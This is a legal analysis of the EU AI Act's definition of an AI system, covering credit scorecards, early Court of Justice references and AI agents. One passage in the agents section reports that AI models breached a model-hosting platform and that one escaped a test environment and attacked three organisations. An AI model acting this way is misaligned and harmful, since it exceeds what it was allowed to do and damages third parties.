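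The last sentence on inference contains another limit. The capacity to infer "transcends basic data processing by enabling learning, reasoning or modelling". Article 3(1) does not mention basic data processing, so this sentence could exclude systems that the article seems to cover. But the sentence is phrased as a description of inference, so anything that infers has, by this description, already gone beyond basic data processing.

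The other seven sentences cause less difficulty. They explain the references to machines, objectives, outputs, environments, autonomy and adaptiveness, and add that an AI system can be part of a product.

### What the Commission leaves out

The European Commission warns against applying the definition mechanically and concludes that no exhaustive list of systems is possible, because each system has its own architecture and functions. It still describes four groups of systems that fall, or may fall, outside the definition, although some of them can infer "in a narrow manner".

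| Group | Examples in the Guidelines | The Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Improving mathematical optimisation | A learned shortcut that speeds up a weather simulation; a model that allocates satellite bandwidth | They do not go beyond basic data processing |
| Basic data processing | Database filters, spreadsheets, sales dashboards | They follow fixed instructions without learning, reasoning or modelling |
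| Classical heuristics | A chess program that evaluates positions with predefined rules | They do not learn from data |
| Simple prediction | Forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average | A basic statistical rule can achieve the same performance |

The group on basic data processing follows quite closely from Recital 12. The others are harder to derive from the AI Act. The chess program searches through possible moves, and the Commission itself lists search methods among the logic-based techniques that enable inference. The Commission also names early expert systems for medical diagnosis as a prominent example of AI, but a few pages later it refers to "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining the difference. Its general reason for the exclusions is that the excluded systems have a limited capacity to analyse patterns and adjust their output autonomously.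 That comes close to requiring adaptiveness, which the legislator made optional.

The Commission accepts that simple prediction systems may technically use machine learning, but excludes them because a basic rule would perform as well. Neither Article 3(1) nor Recital 12 makes the quality of a system's results relevant. Under the Commission's approach, a model that predicts no better than an average because it was badly trained would fall outside the law.

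Regression has caused the most argument. The Commission excludes systems that improve, accelerate or approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". Data Protection Report interpreted this to mean that regression itself could fall outside the definition. It expected lenders and insurers to welcome the change because they often use regression to assess customers.

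The Irish Council for Civil Liberties read the passage differently in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025). In its view, the passage mentions regression only as an example of a method that some other system speeds up, so the AI Act still covers regression when an authority uses it as the model for making decisions about people. That is a fair reading of the grammar, and it makes the exclusion much narrower. However, the Commission's next sentence undermines it by stating that "those models" have the capacity to infer but do not transcend basic data processing.

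Poretschkin and Naeven also find the passage confusing for technical reasons. Fitting a regression is an optimisation because it minimises an error, but so is training almost any other machine learning model. And regression models generally have nothing to do with accelerating or approximating optimisation methods.

The legal objection is more serious. If a regression model infers, as the Commission concedes, it meets the only element of Article 3(1) that is in doubt. The Commission can then exclude it only by treating the recital's phrase on basic data processing as an exception to the article. *Nilsson* does not allow this, and the recital does not support it anyway, since the legislator contrasted inference with basic data processing. ICCL makes the same criticism.

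The Commission adds that long and established use may indicate that a system only does basic data processing. Data Protection Report suggests this is because the AI Act may target new technologies whose risks people do not yet understand. ICCL replies that age is irrelevant. The Court did treat a technique's age as decisive for gene-edited plants, but the recital in that case required a long safety record, and Recital 12 contains no such condition.

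It is uncertain how much weight the Court will give the Guidelines. In its judgments on medical software, the Court cited Commission guidance to support readings it could also draw from the law itself. Most of the Guidelines could support its reading of the AI Act in the same way, but the judges could follow the passage on regression only by departing from the wording of both the article and the recital.

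Linklaters doubts that the confusion matters much in practice. Its lawyers reason that the AI Act's heavy duties apply to a few uses, and that technology sophisticated enough for those uses will often clearly be AI. Credit scoring is an exception, because it is on the list of high-risk uses and lenders still do much of it with simple statistics.

### Two scorecards

Under Annex III of the AI Act, AI systems for evaluating people's creditworthiness or establishing their credit score are high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat these as two distinct uses, as DLA Piper (2026) notes. In the draft, the Commission repeats that a system must meet the definition of an AI system in Article 3(1) before it can be classed as high-risk, and that not every automated decision-making system does.

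Suppose two banks use the same scorecard for small loans. An applicant gets 40 points for a stable income and 25 for having held the same job for two years. Both banks require 60 points for a loan. A nurse with a stable income who changed jobs last spring gets 40 points, and both banks' computers reject her application.

At one bank, five experienced loan officers sat down together and agreed on the weights. At the other, an analyst fitted a logistic regression to 50,000 past loans. The method assumes a formula for the odds of repayment, meaning the probability that a borrower repays divided by the probability that she defaults:

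ln(odds) = b + w₁ × (stable income) + w₂ × (two years in the job)

Each characteristic counts as 1 if the borrower has it and 0 if not. The computer finds the values of b, w₁ and w₂ that make the recorded outcomes of the 50,000 loans most probable. Say it finds w₁ = 1.39 and w₂ = 0.87. The analyst then multiplies each weight by 20 / ln 2, or about 28.9, so that every 20 points double the odds, and rounds the results to 40 and 25 points.

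At one bank, the number 40 therefore reflects the loan officers' shared judgement that income matters more than tenure, while at the other it is the analyst's estimate that, at equal tenure, borrowers with a stable income have four times the odds of repaying.

| Test | Weights from the committee | Weights fitted to 50,000 loans |
|---|---|---|
| Article 3(1), "infers … how to generate outputs" | Doubtful, since people decided how | Met, if the building phase counts |
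| Article 3(1), other required elements | Met | Met |
| Recital 12, rules defined solely by natural persons | Excluded | Not excluded |
| Recital 12, deriving a model from data | No | Yes |
| Guidelines | Outside, as basic data processing | Inside as supervised learning, but perhaps outside as regression |

The Guidelines support two answers on whether the fitted card is an AI system. The Commission describes supervised learning as learning a connection between inputs and outputs from labelled examples and then applying it to new cases. Fitting the card to fifty thousand loans, each marked as repaid or not, matches that description exactly. But the passage on regression may exclude the card from the definition.

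A lawyer for the nurse might argue that the committee's card falls under the definition as an expert system, because it encodes what experienced officers know. This argument is weak because the program only adds two numbers and compares the sum with 60, without reasoning from that knowledge.

The two banks run identical programs, so an inspector who examined only the software could not tell which one is an AI system and would need the development records. If "infers how" refers to the building phase, we should expect identical programs to differ in status, though this may look arbitrary. Two identical plants can likewise have a different status under the old GMO rules, depending on how breeders produced them.

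Few real scorecards are based purely on human judgment or purely on data. Poretschkin and Naeven built two from a public data set of 150,000 borrowers. For one card, software chose which characteristics to use and how to divide each into ranges. For the other, the researchers made these choices by hand, with the help of default statistics. They then fitted the weights of both cards by logistic regression. The cards came out nearly the same. A borrower with one payment between 30 and 59 days late lost 13 points on the automated card and 14 on the manual one. On a common measure of how well a score separates good borrowers from bad, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the cards scored 0.8517 and 0.8502.

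The researchers nevertheless grade the two cards differently, on a scale of how far data shape the way a system turns inputs into outputs:

| Level | What the data determine | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The committee's scorecard |
| 1 | The numbers in a fixed formula | Plain logistic regression; their manual card |
| 2 | The choice between prepared alternatives | Automatic selection of characteristics |
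| 3 | The structure of the method | Decision trees; their automated card |
| 4 | How the system represents its inputs | Neural networks |

The study treats it as certain that level 0 is not AI and that levels 3 and 4 can infer. It treats levels 1 and 2 as unclear and suggests that the Guidelines might exclude level 1. If the Guidelines' passage on regression does exclude level 1, a bank could take its scorecard outside the AI Act by having an employee draw the ranges and pick the characteristics by hand, while the refusals stayed almost the same. The study's advice to assess the whole development process, not just the final formula, is sensible because both scorecards end in an ordinary regression.

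If the loan officers receive the analyst's 40 and 25 and vote to adopt them, people have formally defined the rules. But the Court is unlikely to accept the rules as "solely" their work, given how it has treated attempts to get around a definition. In the SCHUFA case, it looked past the bank's formal decision to the score that largely determined it. A committee that studied default statistics and then chose its own weights would have a much better claim to have defined the rules itself. In their manual card, Poretschkin and Naeven likewise treat ranges that people drew after looking at statistics as human work.

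The European Commission is also wary of evasion when AI systems are classified by risk. Its draft guidance would assess several connected AI systems as one if together they materially influence a decision about a person. Requiring human involvement would not by itself change the classification. These rules do not determine whether a program is an AI system, but a court might apply the same reasoning to the definition in Article 3(1).

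### The case for a narrow reading

A narrow reading would keep both scorecards and the welfare office's program outside the AI Act. Its supporters can argue that Article 3(1) does not define "infers". In everyday language, one could say that a program infers a refusal from an income figure, or that it merely calculates one. The context has to settle which meaning applies, and Recital 12 is the closest context. Using it to choose between two possible meanings does not contradict the article, so *Nilsson* does not rule this out. In *Brain Products* the Court added an unwritten condition to a definition with the help of a much less direct recital.

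The welfare office could use the arguments from the AI Act's title and from the Gmail judgment for its own program, but they apply equally to adding 40 and 25. During drafting, the legislator moved away from a list that covered too much ordinary software.

These arguments are persuasive for the committee's card but much less so for the fitted one. Recital 12 excludes rules that humans alone defined, and no human chose the values 1.39 and 0.87. The legislator described inference as deriving models from data, and a fitted regression is a model derived from data. To exclude the fitted card, a lawyer has to rely on the deletion of the 2021 annex, which is ambiguous, or on the passage in the Guidelines that contradicts the recital.

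### The case for a wide reading

A wide reading of the definition would cover both scorecards. This would serve the aims of the AI Act, which include a high level of protection for fundamental rights, since the nurse suffers the same refusal at either bank. The legislator also called for flexibility in Recital 12 and excluded hand-written rules only there, in a text that is not binding. If the Court treated this exclusion as an exception, it could interpret it strictly, as it did the exemption for mutagenesis.

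A broad definition would also be less burdensome than it seems. CMS argues that the legislator deliberately chose a wide definition and relied on the risk classes to limit which systems face requirements. The Commission similarly observes at the end of the Guidelines that the vast majority of AI systems will face no requirements under the AI Act. A program that sorts a bank's holiday rota could be an AI system, and the bank's only resulting obligation would be a general duty to support its staff's knowledge of AI.

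Useful effect is a further argument for including the fitted card in the definition. Parliament and the Council listed credit scoring as a high-risk use when lenders commonly did it with logistic regression. If regression were outside Article 3(1), the entry in Annex III would miss much of the practice it seems to describe. The entry would still cover lenders that use more complex models, but a court considering its purpose would find it strange to exempt the standard method, and would notice that a lender could avoid the rules by choosing that method.

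The argument is hard to extend to the committee's card. Annex III applies only to AI systems, so listing a use there cannot turn a program into one. Article 10(6) shows that a system without training can be an AI system, but that provision would still have a purpose if it covered only expert systems. To stop the recital from limiting the article, the nurse's lawyer would have to show that "infers" plainly covers adding up points that other people chose. The drafters' wording, "infers … how", makes that difficult.

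On the current texts, the most defensible reading therefore places the committee's scorecard outside the AI Act and the fitted scorecard inside it. The welfare office's program also falls outside. The nurse could then ask only the bank that used the fitted scorecard for an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act, although both banks' computers added the same numbers. The GDPR reduces the difference, because its rules on automated decisions apply to both refusals if no human was really involved.

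## The first AI cases before the Court

The Sofia District Court in Bulgaria made the first two references about the AI Act. Of their 27 questions, 11 refer to Article 86, the source of the nurse's right to an explanation. Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, knew of no earlier case in any EU court that directly invoked the Act's substantive provisions, and thought that neither reference could yet succeed on Article 86. A third case, against Google, is the first about generative AI to reach the Court, but it concerns the rights of press publishers, not the AI Act. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar delivered his Opinion on it in November 2026.

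### A phone bill in Sofia

Yettel Bulgaria, a mobile phone operator, took a customer to court over unpaid bills. According to Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington, the customer replied that the company calculates its fees automatically and that Article 86(1) therefore applies. Judging by the questions, the dispute also concerns compensation for ending the contract. The company seems to have based this compensation on its standard monthly fee, although the two sides had agreed on a lower promotional one.

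*Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) lists the 17 questions the judge sent. Seven of them cite the AI Act. The judge asked, for example, whether the customer can find out which algorithm produces the invoices, whether a court can demand the source code, and whether a human judge may review an automated decision. The other ten concern consumer law. One is whether a consumer should bear part of the costs if the company explained its algorithm only after suing him.

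The right in Article 86(1) is narrower than these questions suggest. It entitles a person to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The organisation using the system must have based the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex III covers credit scoring, some insurance pricing and public benefits, but not telephone bills, so the customer's claim would probably fail even if the billing program were an AI system. It is also doubtful that the program is one, since a program that multiplies minutes by a tariff follows rules set by people.

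The Sofia judge seems to have treated "automated" and "artificial intelligence" as near synonyms. Question 2 refers to artificial intelligence or automated decisions "within the meaning of Article 86", but Article 86 of the AI Act has no category of automated decisions. The GDPR does, so the customer, like the refused welfare applicant, might do better under the GDPR, provided that the invoice affects him significantly. Article 86(3) also limits the new right to cases where other EU law does not already provide it.

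In question 6, the judge asks whether recitals 7 and 8, together with Article 95(2)(a) and a consumer directive, require lawyers or senior judicial officers "with high moral and ethical standards" to be involved when a company uses an automated system in a consumer contract. Article 95 concerns voluntary codes of conduct, and the two recitals describe the Act's general aims and values. No article contains anything like this duty. The Court has held since the German beef case of 1989 that a recital cannot itself be a rule, so this is about the easiest of the 17 questions to answer.

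### An expert's software

The second reference, *DZI – Obshto Zastrahovane* (C-245/25), began as a dispute between two Bulgarian insurers. An expert had used software to help write a report for the court. According to MLex's *Bulgarian questions on 'high-risk AI' reach top EU court* (2026), the program simulates a road traffic accident from data that the expert enters. Its makers had not intended it for the EU market, so the expert adapted it to European standards and checked the results against his professional knowledge.

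EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* reproduces the ten questions. The first asks whether such a program is a high-risk AI system under point 8 of Annex III, which covers the administration of justice. Most of the others ask how much checking and explaining the expert must do. The most pointed, Question 7, asks whether he must give a full account of the algorithm, down to elementary calculations. EU Law Radar points out a problem with either answer. If he must, courts could hardly use proprietary software, because no vendor will disclose that much. If he need not, the software licence would determine how detailed his explanation can be.

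Point 8 covers systems intended for use "by a judicial authority or on their behalf" to help it research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a case. An expert is not a judicial authority, so EU Law Radar concludes that the program falls outside point 8 on a literal reading. It then turns to Recital 61, where the legislator justified the classification by citing "the risks of potential biases, errors and opacity". If the software's output ends up in the judgment, those risks are the same whoever runs the software.

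A lawyer could take this argument further than the commentary does. The words "on their behalf" leave some doubt, because a court-appointed expert does work that the court has asked for. A recital can help to settle such a doubt. Recital 61 also excludes purely ancillary tasks, such as anonymising judgments, because they do not affect the administration of justice in individual cases. An expert's reconstruction of a crash plainly does affect the individual case.

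But the same recital repeats the annex's reference to a judicial authority almost word for word, so the legislator did not use the preamble to describe a wider group of users. The word "intended" is also a problem because, as with medical devices, it refers to the purpose the provider gives the product, and a company that sells crash simulators to engineers may not have courts in mind. The expert may have changed that purpose by using the program for a court report, and Article 25 treats anyone who makes a system high-risk in this way as its provider. That would be a surprising result for an engineer who had only adjusted some settings. Article 7 also lets the Commission add uses to Annex III, which gives the Court less reason to stretch the list.

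EU Law Radar also proposes borrowing the SCHUFA judgment's test of whether the court "draws strongly on" the output. This suits the practical situation, since judges often follow technical experts, but it fits the text less well. In SCHUFA the Court was interpreting "decision", a word the GDPR leaves undefined, whereas point 8 names both the user and the task. Article 86 has a similar gap. It applies when the organisation that uses the system takes the decision, but in Sofia the expert used the software and the judge will decide.

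### Rules that do not apply yet

Both references arrived early. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but most of its provisions apply from later dates. The definition in Article 3(1) and the prohibitions began to apply on 2 February 2025, after the Yettel questions had reached the Court. Inside Global Tech gave 2 August 2026 as the date for Article 86(1). But Article 86 concerns only high-risk systems, and the 2026 amendments postponed the rules for uses such as credit scoring to December 2027, so it is hard to see how anyone could use the article fully before then, even if its own date has passed.

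Two of the Sofia judge's questions in *DZI* address this problem. Question 9 asks whether a national court may request an interpretation of provisions that are in force but not yet applicable. The Court normally answers any question about EU law that a national judge considers necessary, but it refuses hypothetical questions, including those about provisions that cannot affect the outcome of the case. The judge invoked the "obligation not to act", which seems to refer to *Inter-Environnement Wallonie* (1997). In that case, the Court held that, before the deadline for implementing a directive, a Member State must not adopt measures liable to seriously compromise the directive's result. That duty restrains governments but does not give a phone customer or an insurer a new right before the provisions apply.

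Question 10 is about older legal relationships that still have effects when the Act begins to apply. The Court usually applies a new rule to the future effects of a situation that arose under the old one, but not to effects that are already complete. *DZI* therefore has a better chance than *Yettel* of coming under the Act. Yettel's invoices were finished before any of the Act applied, whereas a judgment based on the expert's report in *DZI* could come after the relevant date. However, Article 111 exempts the operators of most high-risk systems already in use when the rules began to apply, unless the design later changes significantly.

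EU Law Radar warns that if national courts could refer questions about a provision before it applies, they could use EU laws in disputes the legislator did not yet mean them to cover. But if they may refer only once the provision applies, companies have to work with an uncertain law for at least as long as the Court takes to reply, which is often a year and a half or more.

Both cases were undecided when Smith wrote about them on 25 May 2026, and EU Law Radar still listed *DZI* as pending in early August. Covington's lawyers had expected a judgment in *Yettel Bulgaria* by mid-2026.

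### How near they come to the definition

None of the 17 questions in *Yettel Bulgaria* asks what an AI system is. The Court could raise the point itself, since it often rewords questions to give the national judge a useful answer. It could say, for instance, that Article 86 requires an AI system as defined in Article 3(1) and that automatic calculation is not enough. But it could equally dismiss these questions because of the dates, or because Annex III does not mention phone bills, and judges tend to prefer the simplest ground for a decision.

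*DZI* comes closer. Its first question is about a program that "generates automated outcomes or uses elements of artificial intelligence", and the word "or" invites the Court to explain that the two are different. The difference is easy to see in accident software. A car's speed at the start of a skid follows from the length of the marks:

v = √(2 × μ × g × d)

Here μ is the friction between tyre and road, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²) and d is the length of the skid. With a friction of 0.7 and marks 25 metres long, the speed is about 18.5 metres per second, or 67 kilometres an hour. A program that only applies this formula follows a rule that people chose, as the committee's scorecard does. If its developers had instead trained a model on thousands of recorded crashes to estimate the speed, it would fall within the definition of AI. Many possible programs fall between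 these two. For example, a program could try thousands of starting speeds and keep the one that best explains where the cars came to rest. The Commission Guidelines are unclear on whether that kind of search counts as AI.

The Court cannot tell from the phrase "elements of artificial intelligence" which kind of program the expert used, and it does not investigate facts. If it says anything about Article 3(1), it will probably repeat the article's wording, perhaps with a reference to Recital 12, and leave the Sofia judge to examine the software. A fuller interpretation is more likely to come from a dispute about a duty that already applies, such as one of the prohibitions, where a company's main defence is that its product is not AI.

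### Dolphins in Lake Balaton

Like Company runs several Hungarian web portals and earns money from the advertisements on them. In July 2023 one portal reported that the singer Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. Somebody later asked Google's chatbot to summarise the article. According to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026), the chatbot described critics' worries and a special pool 25 metres long, 15 wide and 5 deep that would hold 1,000 cubic metres of water. The article contained none of this, and a pool of that size would hold almost twice the stated volume.

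The company sued Google Ireland in Budapest, and its claim covered June 2023 to May 2024. It relied on Article 15(1) of the 2019 directive on copyright in the digital single market, which gives press publishers their own right over the online use of their publications, and it confirmed at the hearing that it claimed no copyright in the articles. The Hungarian court referred four questions. The Commission wanted the Court to reject the whole reference as inadmissible, but Advocate General Szpunar thought the Court could help the referring court. *First Reflections on AG Szpunar's Opinion in Like Company* (João Pedro Quintais, Kluwer Copyright Blog, 2026) quotes him describing that court as "evidently lost in the AI landscape".

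The Opinion has 240 numbered points and 243 footnotes. In Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, the table of contents itself separates a "hypothetical part" from a "relevant part":

| Question | Part | Szpunar's view |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the chatbot's answer make the article available to the public? | Relevant | Yes, if the article's form of expression is systematically recognisable in its answers |
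| 2. Does training a language model involve reproduction? | Hypothetical | Yes |
| 3. Does the exception for text and data mining cover that reproduction? | Hypothetical | As a rule, yes |
| 4. Does the answer reproduce the article? | Relevant | Yes, if it reuses the form of expression so closely that readers no longer need the original |

Szpunar called the training questions hypothetical for two reasons. Nothing showed that Google had trained its models on Like Company's articles, and training is not an "online use" of a press publication, which is all that Article 15 covers. In May 2025, Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Do AI models dream of dolphins in lake Balaton?* had already called the link between the training questions and the facts "spurious at best". He still answered the questions to assist the Court, but warned that some of his views on these matters were provisional and that he might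 refine them in later cases.

### Training and the exception for data mining

Article 4 of the 2019 directive lets anyone copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to them. Article 2(2) defines such mining as "any automated analytical technique" for analysing text and data to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations. Training a language model consists largely of finding patterns in text, so it fits this wording. Szpunar considered the exception's wording, context and purpose and concluded that it generally covers training. Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, reports that Szpunar set the condition that developers may not take works from plainly illegal sources such as pirate sites. Rijo notes that publishers can also opt out.

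Szpunar then checked this result against the three-step test, which EU copyright law takes from international treaties. Under this test, an exception may apply only in special cases, may not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work, and may not unreasonably harm the rightholders. He concluded that the test did not require a different interpretation. He found the second and third steps harder, because he accepted that a market for training licences already exists and that free training would reduce licensing revenue. But he also noted that individual licences would involve considerable transaction costs and that copyright does not protect anyone against competition as such.

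Recital 18 of the directive supports his conclusion. There the legislator wrote that private and public bodies use text and data mining for various purposes, including "the development of new applications or technologies". The definition of text and data mining is already broad, so the recital only explains Article 4, which is the ordinary use of a preamble. Article 53 of the AI Act gives some further support. It requires providers of general-purpose AI models to respect the opt-outs that Article 4 of the directive allows, which would make little sense if the exception had nothing to do with training. The Court took a similar step in *Brain Products*, when it used a later directive's recital to interpret an older definition.

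The gene editing judgment, which read an exemption strictly, is the best precedent against Szpunar. The legislator adopted the copyright directive in 2019, before chatbots like Gemini existed, and the Court usually interprets copyright exceptions strictly too. A rightholder could add that the legislator wanted to help people analyse texts, not to help machines write competing ones. But Recital 17 of the GMO directive required a long safety record, which no new technique could have, whereas Recital 18 of the copyright directive anticipates new technologies. Szpunar's position is at least consistent with the one he took in the case on newspaper videos, where he also interpreted an exclusion as expanding with technology. The Court did not follow him in that case.

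### The chatbot's answers

In retrieval-augmented generation, a chatbot fetches web pages while answering and uses them as material. Szpunar treats this as an online use of a press publication. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), the Spanish version of its press release, it then matters whether the chatbot reached the article unlawfully, for instance by getting around a paywall. It also matters whether the answer only relates the article's facts or reuses its form of expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original.

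The distinction between facts and expression depends partly on a scope-limiting recital. Article 15 excludes hyperlinks, private uses by individuals and very short extracts, but not facts. The legislator put that limit in Recital 57, under which the publishers' rights should not extend to "mere facts reported in press publications". The press release bases the limit on the purpose of the right, which is to protect investment in a publication and not to give publishers a monopoly over news. Copyright law has also long protected expression and left facts free. If the Court agrees, it will give full effect to an exclusion that no article expresses, as the welfare office wants it to do with Recital 12. The office would still have to show that its exclusion has equally strong support outside the preamble.

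The provider is responsible for infringing answers if they are inherent in its business model or if it has not taken credible and effective measures against them. Szpunar rejected Google's argument that a publisher who leaves articles open to everyone has implicitly agreed to this use. A paraphrased answer can still infringe. But this did little to help the publisher's own claim. Rijo reports that the publisher's only example, the dolphin summary, did not appear to meet the test, and Szpunar thought Google seemed to have appropriate measures in place.

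### First responses

Researchers had urged caution well before the Opinion. The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the Request for Preliminary Ruling* called the reference factually unclear and warned that a rash decision could push Europe towards an economy of licences in which foreign multinationals offer AI as a service. In *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright?*, Guadamuz (2026) was troubled by Szpunar's questions at the hearing, which he thought confused training with retrieving articles, but the Opinion carefully separates the two.

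Quintais, who helped draft the Society's comment, found the Opinion thoughtful and systematic. The Society had asked the Court to rule only on the press publishers' right and not to draw general lessons from such unclear facts. Quintais noted that the Society had not proposed anything like the Opinion's test of recognisability and substitution.

Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, was more critical. He counted 34 statements about the market in the Opinion and found no source for 18 of them, though he accepted that this does not make them wrong. His more damaging objection is to Szpunar's statement that publishers are in a "strong bargaining position" because chatbots need their articles and publishers can block access. A few points earlier, Szpunar had acknowledged that Google uses the same bots for its chatbot as for its search engine, so a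 publisher who blocks them may lose visibility in search. Schrepel concludes that a publisher cannot easily refuse Google, while Google can replace one publisher with another. The objection weakens the claim that the proposed reading strikes a fair balance, but it does not affect the distinction between facts and expression.

Google welcomed the part of the opinion about training, according to AFP's *la justice européenne appelée à trancher sur les atteintes à la presse* (2026). A spokesperson said the Advocate General had recognised that EU law permits training on publicly accessible information. This describes his opinion accurately, but he expressed that view on questions he advised the Court not to answer.

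The judges are now deliberating, and AFP expects a judgment within about six months of the Opinion. If they follow Szpunar on admissibility, they will not rule on training, and lawyers will have only his view to cite on that question. Hungarian courts have since referred two more cases on generative AI and copyright, *Manchester United Fanatics Klub* (C-806/26) and *Mobilguru* (C-829/26), and either could give the Court another opportunity to do so.

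## AI agents: six systems tested against the definition

None of these first cases concerns an AI agent. An agent is a system that uses an AI model and tools to pursue a goal over several steps with little human direction. In late 2026 people ask agents to book travel, order goods, and write and run code, and the companies that make agents use them to develop the next models. Some agents have also done things nobody asked for. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

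The AI Act does not define "agent". According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, it does not need to, because the definitions of an AI system in Article 3(1) and of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63) "are sufficient to cover AI agents". The Commission also calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary". Six examples test its claim:

| System | Articles | Recitals | Closest judgment | Main dispute |
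|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent that books, buys and writes code | 3(1) | 12, 97 | Gene editing (2018): a definition can cover later techniques | Almost none |
| 2. Ordinary software written by an AI | 3(1) | 12 | *Peugeot Deutschland*: a recital could not add to a definition | Whether it infers |
| 3. Human-written workflow with one call to a model | 3(1), 6(3) | 12, 53 | *Snitem*: only the qualifying module counts | Where the system ends |
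| 4. Agents that create or modify one another | 3(3), 3(23), 25 | 12 | SkypeOut: the company that answers to customers is responsible | Who is the provider |
| 5. Agent used only inside its laboratory | 2(1), 2(6), 2(8) | 25, 97 | Gene editing (2018): an exemption read strictly | Exclusions |
| 6. General agent with a disclaimer | 3(12), 25 | 97, 100 | *Diagramm Halbach*: both intention and capability count | Whether it is high-risk |

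### A trip to Lisbon

A user tells an agent to book a flight to Lisbon for under €200 and a hotel near the conference centre. The agent searches several sites, compares prices, fills in forms, pays with a stored card and writes a short script that puts the times in the user's calendar. A language model chooses each step. Ordinary software passes the model's instructions to the browser or the payment service and returns the results.

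The phrase "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" describes how a credit scorecard is built much better than how it is used. It also describes the booking agent in use, because the agent receives a goal and works out how to reach it. No one wrote a rule for the Lisbon booking, so the exclusion in Recital 12 does not help the provider.

Autonomy is just as easy to establish, because Recital 12 requires only some independence from human involvement. An agent has that independence even if the user must approve every payment, because it chooses the flight and prepares the order before the user clicks. The European Commission reads the recital as excluding only systems designed to run solely with full manual human involvement. Article 3(1) refers to "varying levels of autonomy" and sets no upper limit, so an agent that exceeds its instructions is still an AI system.

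The strongest textual argument that the definition does not cover agents is that the article lists predictions, content, recommendations and decisions, whereas buying a ticket is an act. But the list is open, and the model acts by producing text that other software carries out. The article also refers to outputs influencing "physical or virtual environments". A provider might add that the legislator was not thinking of agents. But the Court read the definition of a GMO as open to techniques that scientists developed later, and the AI Act's legislator asked for flexibility.

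A company could still dispute which part of the agent is the system. Under Recital 97, a general-purpose model becomes an AI system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. A travel company that builds an agent on another company's model is therefore the provider of the system but not of the model.

This also affects who supervises it. According to *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, a Commission text from July 2026, the AI Office, which is the Commission department that oversees general-purpose models, enforces the transparency rules and prohibitions for systems from the same provider as the underlying model. National authorities are responsible for most other systems. Two nearly identical booking agents could therefore have different supervisors if only one comes from the same provider as its model.

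The resulting duties are fairly light. An agent that phones a restaurant must be designed so that the person who answers knows it is an AI. The Commission also points to the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people, which may require safeguards in an agent's design. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, describes much the same combination of general-purpose and transparency rules (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems*).

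### Software that a model wrote

Suppose an official at the welfare office asks a coding agent to replace the office's old program. The agent writes 300 lines of ordinary code that do the same job, with fixed limits on income and savings. No model runs when the office uses the program, and the same figures always produce the same answer. But a model wrote the rules, and Recital 12 excludes systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons".

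The refused applicant cannot establish that the program is an AI system just by showing that it falls outside the exclusion, because the program must still meet Article 3(1). In Peugeot's case, a recital stated that the definition should include commercial communication, but the Court still held that a promotional channel fell outside the definition because it did not meet the article's test. Recital 12 gives the applicant less support than that recital gave in Peugeot's case, because it does not state that software written by AI should be covered.

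Her better argument relies on the building phase. The bank's fitted scorecard falls within the definition, although it only adds two numbers, because software derived those numbers from past loans. She could argue that if running a regression program once is enough, running a language model once should be too. Recital 12 refers to deriving "models or algorithms" from "inputs or data", and an instruction to a coding agent is an input.

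The answer should depend on what the model contributed. If the official took the limits from the housing law and the agent only put them into code, people defined the rules. The exclusion should then still apply, because the recital refers to who defined the rules, not who wrote the code. If the official instead gave the agent 10,000 old files and asked it to find the limits that best matched past decisions, the program resembles the fitted scorecard and is probably an AI system.

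The hard case lies between these two. The official asks only for "a program that screens out people who shouldn't get the allowance", and the agent picks a savings limit of €9,000. Nobody at the office can explain why. No human defined that limit, but the agent did not derive it from data about applicants either. The applicant could argue that the AI Act is meant to address exactly this opacity. The office could answer that the coding agent is the system that made the inference, and that the program is its output, like a letter written by a chatbot.

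The office has the better argument on the text, and the consequences support it. Every request for software leaves some choices open. If letting a model make those choices were enough to make the software an AI system, a payroll script or a holiday calendar written with a coding agent would qualify, but the legislator wanted to distinguish AI systems from "simpler traditional software systems". A court should be more suspicious of a lender that has an agent rewrite a trained model as a thousand if-then rules, because those rules come from data and the agent has only changed their form.

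### One call to a model

Suppose the office keeps its hand-written program but lets applicants upload a photograph of a payslip. A language model reads the monthly income and passes the figure to the old rules. It misreads €1,180 as €1,780, and the program refuses the allowance. The AI system could be the payslip reader alone or the whole program.

If the whole program is the AI system, the office has built a high-risk system for deciding on public benefits and will have a provider's duties once those rules apply. If only the payslip reader counts, the office may have very few duties. Article 6(3) exempts some systems that would otherwise be high-risk, including those that perform a "narrow procedural task", unless they profile people. One example of such a task in Recital 53 is turning unstructured data into structured data, which is what the reader does.

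The office would cite Recital 12, under which an AI system can be a component of a product, and *Snitem*, where only the qualifying modules of a medical program fell under the law. It could add that text-recognition software has used trained models for decades. On the wide view, many old programs would be AI systems because they can read a scanned form. The applicant would reply that the figure the software reads from the form has no use except as an input to the refusal, and that the Court called it artificial to separate the beginning and end of Peugeot's advertisement from the rest.

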